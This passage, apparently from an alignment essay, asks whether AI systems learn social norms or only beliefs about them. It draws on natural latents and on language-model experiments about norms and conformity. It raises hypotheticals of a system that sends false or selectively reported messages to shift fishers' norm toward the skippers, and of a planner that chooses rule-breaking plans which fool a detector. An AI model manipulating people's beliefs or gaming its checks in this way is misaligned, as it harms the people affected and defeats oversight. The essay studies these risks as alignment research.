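| Pattern B | 80 of the 100 fishers accept equal sharing | 20 do |
| Pattern C | 20 accept it | 80 do |
| Faulty scales | tonight's shares were equal, as the rule requires | half of them were a kilogram short |
| Skippers | the rule is equal shares | the fishers scold any crew that doesn't give its skipper double |
| Recent change | last year's rule still holds | most members now hold one another to a new one |
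| Another group | people inland think the fishers are paid by seniority | the fishers share equally |

Patterns B and C are of limited use here because whether they separate N from T depends on the definition of a norm. A model that labeled equal sharing the norm in pattern B would be right on Bicchieri's account and wrong on Brennan and colleagues' account. So a model's answers about pattern B can show which definition its concept fits, but not that the concept is mistaken.

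Cases of faulty scales are clearer, because if the rule is about weight, the short shares broke it under every theory of norms. The skippers' case is also useful, unless you think a group's rule is whatever its members explicitly say it is.

Beliefs about a norm can lag behind a recent change in it. Suppose that 70 of a cooperative's 100 fishers agree on Monday to divide the catch by hours worked, and begin to hold one another to it while the other 30 are still at sea. Until they land, those 30 are wrong about the cooperative's rule. A model trained only on last year's records is wrong in the same way. Lin's model gives another reason to expect a lag, since its members underestimate how far their group's opinion has moved. The use of words can lag too, as in the studies by Guala and colleagues, where many people still called abandoned dollar bills money though few thought that the bills still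 counted as money there. A detector trained on their use of the word "money" would track something other than the current rule.

Judgments about another group's norm matter most in practice, because the people who label data often don't belong to the groups they label. Outsiders' opinions don't help make the norm, so outsiders can be as wrong about it as people once were about gold. If a labeller who lives inland judges a division among fishers by the custom of her own town, a model trained on her labels learns neither the fishers' norm nor their beliefs about it.

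### Natural latents

Engineers train many models only to predict, without telling them which concepts to use. Wentworth thinks such models still tend to learn many of the concepts people have, because some concepts are natural abstractions, which summarise the information about a thing that is relevant far away. For example, it can matter to someone across a field that a tree is there, but the exact position of each molecule in it makes no noticeable difference to them.

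Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a more precise version of the idea. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the parts of some system, and let Λ be a latent variable. Λ is a natural latent over those parts if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: the parts are independent of one another given Λ, so that P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
- Redundancy: anyone could work out Λ from any one of the parts alone. In the approximate version, the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one part, H(Λ | Xᵢ), is at most some small number ε.

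Their standard example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Given the temperature, the molecules in one corner carry no further information about those in a distant corner, and either corner is enough to work out the temperature. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an earlier essay, uses the example of dogs, whose general properties are what we can learn about one dog by studying another.

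Natural latents matter for alignment because they allow translation between minds. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but use different latent variables, each of which makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

1. If Alice can work out her variable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, then X₁ and X₂ share that information.
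2. Bob's variable makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so it must contain everything that they share, including Alice's variable.
3. Conversely, Bob could simply use X₁ as his variable, since X₂ is trivially independent of X₁ once one knows X₁. For Alice's variable to be a function of his even then, it must be possible to work it out from X₁. The same goes for X₂.

If a norm were a natural latent, any model that predicted a group as well as its members do would have to contain the norm in some form. But natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some fixed constraint links the parts and the parts are independent given its value.

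In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values. He has since explained that his claim was about the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about. He thinks these are likely to be natural abstractions, but is agnostic about whether human values themselves are, partly because values differ so much between cultures. Similarly, hours at sea, kilograms of fish and hungry children may all be natural abstractions even if no natural abstraction determines how to weigh them against one another when judging fairness.

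Little of this work deals with social concepts. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for returning to gases, dogs and trees and very rarely discussing anything like friendship or loyalty. It lists monogamy among the examples to work through later. A comment on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* suggests why conventions may be harder. Many different sounds count as the word "stop", but the word is useful because other minds respond to it.

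### What explains the pooling in pattern B

A small calculation illustrates how the theory might apply to norms, though it leaves out most of what real fishers do. Suppose that an observer has seen many cooperatives, split equally among patterns A to D. As before, a fisher pools her catch only if she thinks that most of the others believe she ought to. The parts of the system are what two fishers, Ann and Bob, do with their fish.

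Shared expectations are then an exact natural latent. The fishers expect sharing in patterns A and B, so Ann and Bob both pool, but they don't expect it in C and D, so neither pools. Once the observer knows what the fishers expect, watching Ann doesn't help her predict what Bob will do. She can work out what they expect by watching either Ann or Bob.

The number of fishers who privately accept the rule fails both conditions. If 80 accept it, the harbour is equally likely to be in pattern A or pattern C. Ann and Bob then each have a 50% chance of pooling, and the chance that both pool is 50%, not the 25% it would be if their choices were independent. An observer who sees Ann pool also learns nothing about private opinion, since the harbour could be in pattern A or pattern B.

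So shared expectations, not private attitudes, explain the fishers' public behaviour in pattern B. This fits Bicchieri's theory, but the assumption that fishers act only on expectations came from that theory. Private attitudes explain other things, such as how the fishers would vote in a secret ballot. If the observer saw ballots instead of baskets, and the parts were groups of 25 voters, the level of private support would be close to a natural latent, because each group's votes would nearly always show whether 80 or 20 of the 100 fishers accept the rule. Which variable is natural therefore depends on what the observer sees. For a model trained mostly on public behaviour, it is more useful to represent what people expect of one another than what they privately think.

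The result changes if patterns B and C are rare. Suppose each makes up 1% of harbours, and A and D make up 49% each. Private support and shared expectations then match in 98% of harbours, and private support fails each of the two conditions by only 0.14 bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. An observer who tolerates an error of that size could treat either variable as a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that two approximate natural latents over the same parts nearly determine each other. This is reassuring about most harbours, but it doesn't help with those in pattern B or C, where the two variables differ.

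### Whether the distinction matters for norms

One could object that a system that confuses N with T will make a few mistakes about particular norms but otherwise do no harm. Believing that the diamond is in the vault doesn't put it there, but if nearly everyone in a harbour believes that the others expect equal sharing, and acts on that belief, that is most of what it takes for equal sharing to be the norm. The objection seems largely right about systems that only describe norms. An anthropologist who asked the fishers about their rule and believed them would usually get it right.

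It is less convincing about systems that make plans. A detector's 98% is an average over ordinary cases, and a planner doesn't choose its cases at random. Suppose a system considers 1,000 ways to divide the catch and the T detector approves 500 of them, ten of which break the rule in ways the fishers wouldn't notice. A random pick from the 500 has a 2% chance of being one of those ten. But if breaking the rule saves money, and the system picks the cheapest plan that passes, it will probably choose one of them. The vault has the same problem, because a search for plans whose video looks good can find ones that fool the camera.

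People who ask a system to be fair may also mean critical fairness, a standard beyond any accepted norm. A system could then identify the norm in force perfectly and still cheat the winter crews every evening. The gap that mattered would be between the norm and what is really fair, and nobody knows how large it is. How the system could learn about that gap depends on what critical fairness is. If Hume was right, the system would need to know the effects of the rules, and people can be fooled about effects just as they can about diamonds. If the strict conventionalists are right, critical fairness is more like Wentworth's ghosts because the term refers to nothing, and the objection is strongest on that view.

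Even a perfect detector of N wouldn't stop a system from changing the norm by influencing what people believe. Suppose the skippers own the system that divides the catch. Its instructions are to follow the norm in force, which is equal sharing, and to give the skippers as much as it can. It sends every fisher a message saying that most of the others now think skippers deserve double. The fishers believe it, start expecting one another to give skippers double, and scold crews that refuse, so double shares become the norm in force.

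The detector correctly classified double shares as a breach of the norm before the message, and a month later it correctly classifies them as following the norm. It has been right every time, so checking its accuracy would not reveal a problem. If a thief swapped the diamond for a fake, the diamond would still be gone, and an honest reporter would report that. A measurement would likewise detect Ann's hunger, whatever the system had persuaded her neighbours to think. But an honest reporter in the harbour, asked whether the division follows the norm, would truthfully answer yes.

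Engineers could have the system enforce the norm as it stood on some date, but then it would go on enforcing equal shares after the fishers had dropped them for good reasons of their own. Engineers could instead tell it to follow whatever norm the fishers would have had without its influence, but someone would have to work out what that norm was.

Another approach is to ask how the norm changed. Suppose the system announces in both C and D that 80 fishers favour equal sharing, which is true in C but false in D. If the fishers believe it and begin to share, C turns into A and D turns into B. Everyone in both harbours now pools fish and scolds people who don't, so a detector of the norm in force finds no difference. But whether the system's messages changed what people expect, and whether those messages were true, are factual questions much like the one about the diamond. A reporter that answered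 them honestly would distinguish the two harbours.

Those questions would miss, for example, a system that held frequent ballots and announced only the results that suited the skippers, because it would never send a false message.

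## What experiments with language models show about norms

Researchers can compare a language model's answers with survey results to test whether it has learned a norm or only what people think about it. A model would do well on most surveys either way, but a few experiments use cases where people are wrong about one another.

### Reading in church

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used ratings of how appropriate 37 kinds of behaviour are in each of 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. A sample of 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the 555 combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average rating for each combination.

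GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings and were off by 0.68 points on average. None of the 555 people gave ratings that close to the average. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers tested later, each came closer than at least 98% of people. The models tended to make the same mistakes. Three of the four rated reading in church far too low, perhaps because people took it to mean reading hymn books and the models interpreted it as reading novels.

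The comparison with people favors the models, because the models had to predict the average rating while the people gave their own. If half the people rate something 2 and the other half rate it 8, the average is 5, a rating nobody gave. A model that predicts 5 is then exactly right, while every person is 3 points off.

Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who judge an act inappropriate are mostly reporting what they think the shared standard is. If so, the ratings measure something close to second-order beliefs. If people gave their private opinions instead, the ratings measure first-order beliefs, but the model's score is the same in either case.

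But it matters a great deal in pattern B of the fishing cooperative, where 20 of the 100 fishers accept equal sharing and everyone believes that 80 do. Suppose a survey asks the fishers how appropriate it is to keep one's own catch. If they give their private opinions, the 80 doubters might say 8 and the 20 supporters 0, for an average of 6.4. If they report what they think the group's standard is, nearly all of them will say 0. A model that predicted 6.4 would get a perfect score in the first case, but a newcomer who relied on it would keep her fish, and people would shun her.

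So a high score shows that a model knows the average answer, but not that it knows the norm as something distinct from it.

### Predicting a public's mistake

The climate survey by Andre and his co-authors is a harder test, because people in all 125 countries underestimated how many others would pay to fight global warming. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) asked four models to predict these underestimates, which are closer to empirical expectations than to normative ones.

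In the fullest version of the prompt, a model received a country's name, statistics such as average age, GDP per person and inequality, and the share of people who had said they would pay (62.2% in Argentina). The model then estimated what people in that country thought the share was. Claude 3.5 Haiku did best, with an average error of 4.60 percentage points on the test countries, about as good as the 4.79 points of an ordinary regression that used the same statistics.

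The models either received the share of people who would actually pay or did without it, so they never had to predict it. This matters because at least three kinds of model are possible, and the table shows how each would describe the world as a whole.

| | People who would pay | What people guess |
|---|---|---|
| Survey result | 69% | 43% |
| Model that knows both | 69% | 43% |
| Model that assumes people judge each other correctly | 69% | 69% |
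| Model that shares the public's mistake | 43% | 43% |

Powdthavee and Geiger scored only predictions of the public's guess. That guess differed from the true share by about 29 points on average, so a model that reported the true share instead would have been wrong by that much. Claude's error was only 7.6 points when it was given just a country's name, so it wasn't reporting the true share. But a model that shared the public's mistake would have scored as well as one that knew both numbers.

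Giving the models the true share also had mixed effects. Claude's error fell to 5.4 points, but GPT-4o mini's rose from 9.0 to 13.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 13.0 to 14.9. With the full prompt, these two models predicted gaps only about half as large as the real ones. They evidently gave too much weight to what people really thought.

Powdthavee and Geiger think the better models work out the public's guess from the true share. They tested this by replacing high shares with 15% and low shares with 75%. Claude's average error rose by only 0.8 points, which could be chance, whereas a model calculating from the share should have made much larger errors. Swapping the countries' names also made almost no difference, so it is unclear what Claude relied on. The survey's results were public before Claude's training data ended, and Powdthavee and Geiger can't fully rule out that some models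 remembered them.

They report a correlation of 0.77 across countries between the gap implied by Claude's predictions and the real gap. But both gaps are measured from the same true share, so some correlation could appear even if Claude had guessed the same number for every country.

A better test would give models only the name of a country and ask for both numbers. This would take little work because the survey data already exist, but models that may have read the published results would need to be tested on newer data.

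### Playing the students

Another way to get both numbers is to have a model play the members of a group. In *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) had four models play the Princeton students in Prentice and Miller's study of drinking. Each simulated student rated their own comfort with campus drinking, then their friends' and the average student's.

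The researchers tested whether models imitate people better in stages. One call to the model turns a participant's profile into personality traits, a second predicts how such a person would feel in the situation, and a third chooses the answers. For this study, the four models scored between 0.81 and 0.91, where 1 means perfect agreement with the human results. Without information about the participants, they scored between 0.75 and 0.88.

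These scores are easier to get than they seem. For ratings on the 11-point scale, the researchers divided the difference between the simulated and human results by 10 and subtracted that from 1. The real students rated the average student's comfort 1.7 points above their own, so a simulated class with no gap, and therefore no pluralistic ignorance, would still score 0.83 on that comparison.

The score for the gaps also depends on whether self, friends and the average student come out in the right order. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.98 on this part without any description of the participants, which required getting the order right. So it had some information about both the students' attitudes and their mistaken idea of one another. But Prentice and Miller's study is famous, and although the prompts left out its results, they may have been in Gemini's training data.

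The materials for this experiment came from *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a different standard. The researchers run the original statistical tests on the simulated answers, then check whether the conclusions match those from the human data and whether the effects are similar in size. Across 12 classic studies, 10 models and four ways of setting up the simulated participants, they found only "limited and inconsistent" agreement. Larger models didn't reliably do better.

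### Who is expected to punish whom

A norm also involves expectations about what happens to people who break it. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), including Bicchieri, tested whether language models share people's expectations about these reactions. They took 450 descriptions of norm violations from a collection based on everyday situations and asked 871 Americans how close friends and relatives, more distant acquaintances, and strangers would and should react. The possible reactions included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting or avoiding the person, and telling the authorities.

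People expected strangers to do nothing 60% of the time, compared with 38% for acquaintances and 22% for close friends and relatives. They expected direct confrontation mainly from people close to the offender. The six models, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, expected more punishment than people did, and the extra punishment was mostly gossip and verbal confrontation. When asked what observers should do instead of what they would do, the models shifted from gossip towards confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

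Rai and colleagues call this a test of second-order social reasoning because it concerns norms about enforcing norms. This differs from testing second-order beliefs. Asking what observers would do elicits an empirical expectation about enforcement. Asking what observers should do seems to elicit the participant's own opinion, a first-order belief, although the researchers interpret it as involving beliefs about what others expect.

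The study also compares the models with what people expect rather than with what they do. Rai and colleagues note that people may overestimate how much others punish, in which case the models exaggerate a mistake people already make.

The researchers worry that this could create pluralistic ignorance. A fisher who doubts the rule of equal sharing might ask a chatbot what would happen if she kept her catch. If it exaggerates her neighbours' anger, she has another reason to pool her fish and hide her doubts. If enough fishers consult the same chatbot, its mistaken prediction could help make itself true, because on several accounts of norms, the expectation of punishment helps sustain them.

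### Working out which rule a group enforces

In all the experiments so far, models could draw on what they had read about people. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can discover a rule it has never seen. A small model, Gemma 3 4B, joined two other language models that were discussing difficult exam questions. Those two followed an arbitrary rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the rule, they answered it only with "No response." Following the rule gave the newcomer access to their reasoning, which improved its answers.

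This experiment tests knowledge of the norm in force more directly than a survey does, because the researchers wrote the rule themselves and nobody's opinion of it affects the scoring.

A newcomer that could look back at only its last ten debates rarely followed the rule, even when the researchers used a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet. Newcomers did far better with an added component that looked for a norm in the members' behaviour and edited the newcomer's messages to fit. Success still varied a lot with the type of rule and the model used for the component.

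Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members quirks that had nothing to do with the rule, and the newcomers copied these as well. In one group, the rule was to include a certain symbol, and the quirks were a different symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". The component's inferred rule required all four in every message. A newcomer could in principle have avoided this rule-level error by noticing that a member who lacked a quirk went unpunished.

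Copying everything makes sense when it has no drawback, so the researchers introduced one by limiting messages to 200 words and giving members quirks such as writing a sonnet before answering. The newcomers kept copying, ran out of room, followed the rule less, and answered fewer questions correctly. Preschool children seem to do better, since they copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback.

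The members of these groups all follow and enforce the rule, and none has a private opinion that the others could misjudge. So the experiment can distinguish a norm from a habit, but not from beliefs about the norm.

### Agents with secret opinions

YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, gave agents private opinions. Each of 100 scenarios put 20 copies of the same model into a discussion of a policy, such as a neighbourhood association's plan to ban petrol leaf blowers. YS told 16 of them that they privately opposed the policy and four that they supported it. The agents first gave their true opinions in private. Then some of them spoke in two rounds of public discussion, where each could read what the others had said.

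YS tested eight models. The share of opponents who conformed in public ranged from 64% for GPT-4o mini to 94% for Kimi K2.7. These figures depend on the scoring, which looked for words such as "support" and "concerns" and counted neutral statements as conformity. People who judged a sample of the statements found somewhat more conformity, so the scoring probably didn't inflate the result.

The prompts are a bigger worry, because they told the opponents to try to fit in and described signs that most people supported the policy. When YS removed both of these, 52% to 92% still conformed, and YS concluded that the behaviour comes from the interaction rather than the instructions. But the prompts still described who had endorsed the policy, sometimes adding that opposition would look bad, and still told the four supporters to speak up for it. The effects of the instructions were also erratic.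 When YS removed only the signs of majority support, conformity fell in seven models but rose from 79% to 97% in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Conformity alone isn't enough to show pluralistic ignorance, so after the discussion YS also asked the opponents privately what share of the group opposed the policy. The correct answer was 80%.

| Model | Opponents who conformed | Average estimate of opposition | Opponents who put it below half |
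|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 66% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 49% | 58% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 94% | 42% | 0.1% |

All three averages are too low, which suggests that the agents treated some of the public agreement as sincere. But most of the GPT-4o mini agents correctly estimated that most of the group opposed the policy, which is closer to preference falsification than to pluralistic ignorance. Only GPT-4o clearly shows the pattern that YS set out to find. The two figures for Kimi K2.7 can't both be right, since the average can't be 42% if nearly all the agents answered at least 50%.

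YS also tried to get the agents to voice their opposition. In one version, an agent said that it had concerns and asked whether it was the only one. In another, it announced that an anonymous poll had found 80% of the group opposed. If false beliefs about others' views kept the agents quiet, the poll should have worked better than the question. It did for Llama 3.3 70B, where the share of scenarios with a large rise in open opposition was 9% with the question and 36% with the poll. But the share fell from 48% to 25% for GPT-4o and from 14% to 8% for GPT-4o mini, and it was zero both times for Kimi K2.7. Perhaps some agents didn't believe the poll. But the result also fits the simpler explanation that many agents conformed because their prompts described a situation in which people usually conform.

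Private and public states are, in one respect, easier to tell apart in these groups than in any human one. YS wrote the agents' private opinions, could question each agent without the others knowing, and could read everything anyone said. No researcher has that access to the fishers. But each private opinion is a paragraph in a prompt. An agent that speaks in favour of a policy it opposes according to its prompt may be hiding an opinion, or may just be weighing one part of its instructions against another. Ross and Wang's doubts about whether people always have a true private opinion seem to apply even more strongly here.

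### Conventions that agents make themselves

The agents in these two experiments entered groups whose rules or policies a researcher had already written. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli let agents develop their own convention. In each round, two agents picked a name from the same list without seeing each other's choice. They gained if the names matched and lost if they didn't, and each agent could remember only its own recent rounds. Whole populations came to use a single name. Some names became the convention more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference between them. A large enough minority that stuck to a different name could also convert the rest.

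The name the agents settle on is close to a convention in Lewis's sense, since it doesn't matter which name they use as long as they all use the same one. Their own choices make that name the convention, so even an outside model that had read everything ever written about naming would have to look at this population to find out which name the agents use.

No agent has a reason to dislike the winning name, so the agents have no dislike to hide. The game also doesn't require any agent to think that others ought to use the name. The experiment shows that language models can create a convention, but a norm of fairness requires much more.

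An experiment with a design between this one and YS's would be more informative about norms. Agents could divide a catch over many rounds. They would have different interests in how it was divided, and they could refuse to deal with anyone they thought had taken too much. If a rule emerged, researchers could ask each agent privately how it would vote on the rule and how it expected the others to vote. Any mistakes the agents made about one another would come from their group's history rather than from a prompt.

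### Looking inside the model

An answer to a question about a norm may not show which concepts the model used. Researchers can sometimes learn more from its activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. A common tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from these numbers.

Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang (2024) used such probes in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. They gave models short stories in which a character holds a true or false belief. With the probes, they could determine from a model's activations whether the belief was correct from the character's point of view and whether it was correct from the point of view of someone who knew the whole story. Altering these activations greatly changed the models' performance on questions about beliefs. This suggests that the models use separate representations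 of what is true and what someone believes is true.

These stories were about plain facts, where what the character thinks has no effect on the truth. None of the norm experiments described above looks inside the models. The missing experiment would do for a group's norm what Zhu and his colleagues did for a character's belief. It could go as follows:

1. Write stories about many harbours, varying three things separately: what the fishers privately think of a rule, what they think the others think of it, and which rule they hold one another to.
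2. Train a probe to detect each of the three from the model's activations.
3. Train a fourth probe to detect whether the model takes the rule to be the harbour's norm, using only harbours where the three agree. Then see which of them this probe follows in harbours where they differ.
4. Alter the activations that the fourth probe relies on, and check whether the model changes its answer about what the norm is, its answer about what the fishers believe, or both.

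Some of the rules should be ones the model itself calls unfair when asked, because otherwise a probe might pick up the model's own view of fairness instead of the view it attributes to the fishers. The stories should also leave some things for the model to infer, such as private doubts that show only in what a fisher says at home. If a story simply states that 20 of the 100 fishers accept the rule, a probe might detect only that the number 20 is in the text.

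The harbours where fishers say they share equally but enforce a double share for skippers would be more revealing than pattern B, where the right answer depends on how a norm is defined. If the fourth probe indicated equal sharing in those harbours, the model would probably be representing what the fishers say about their norm rather than the rule they enforce.
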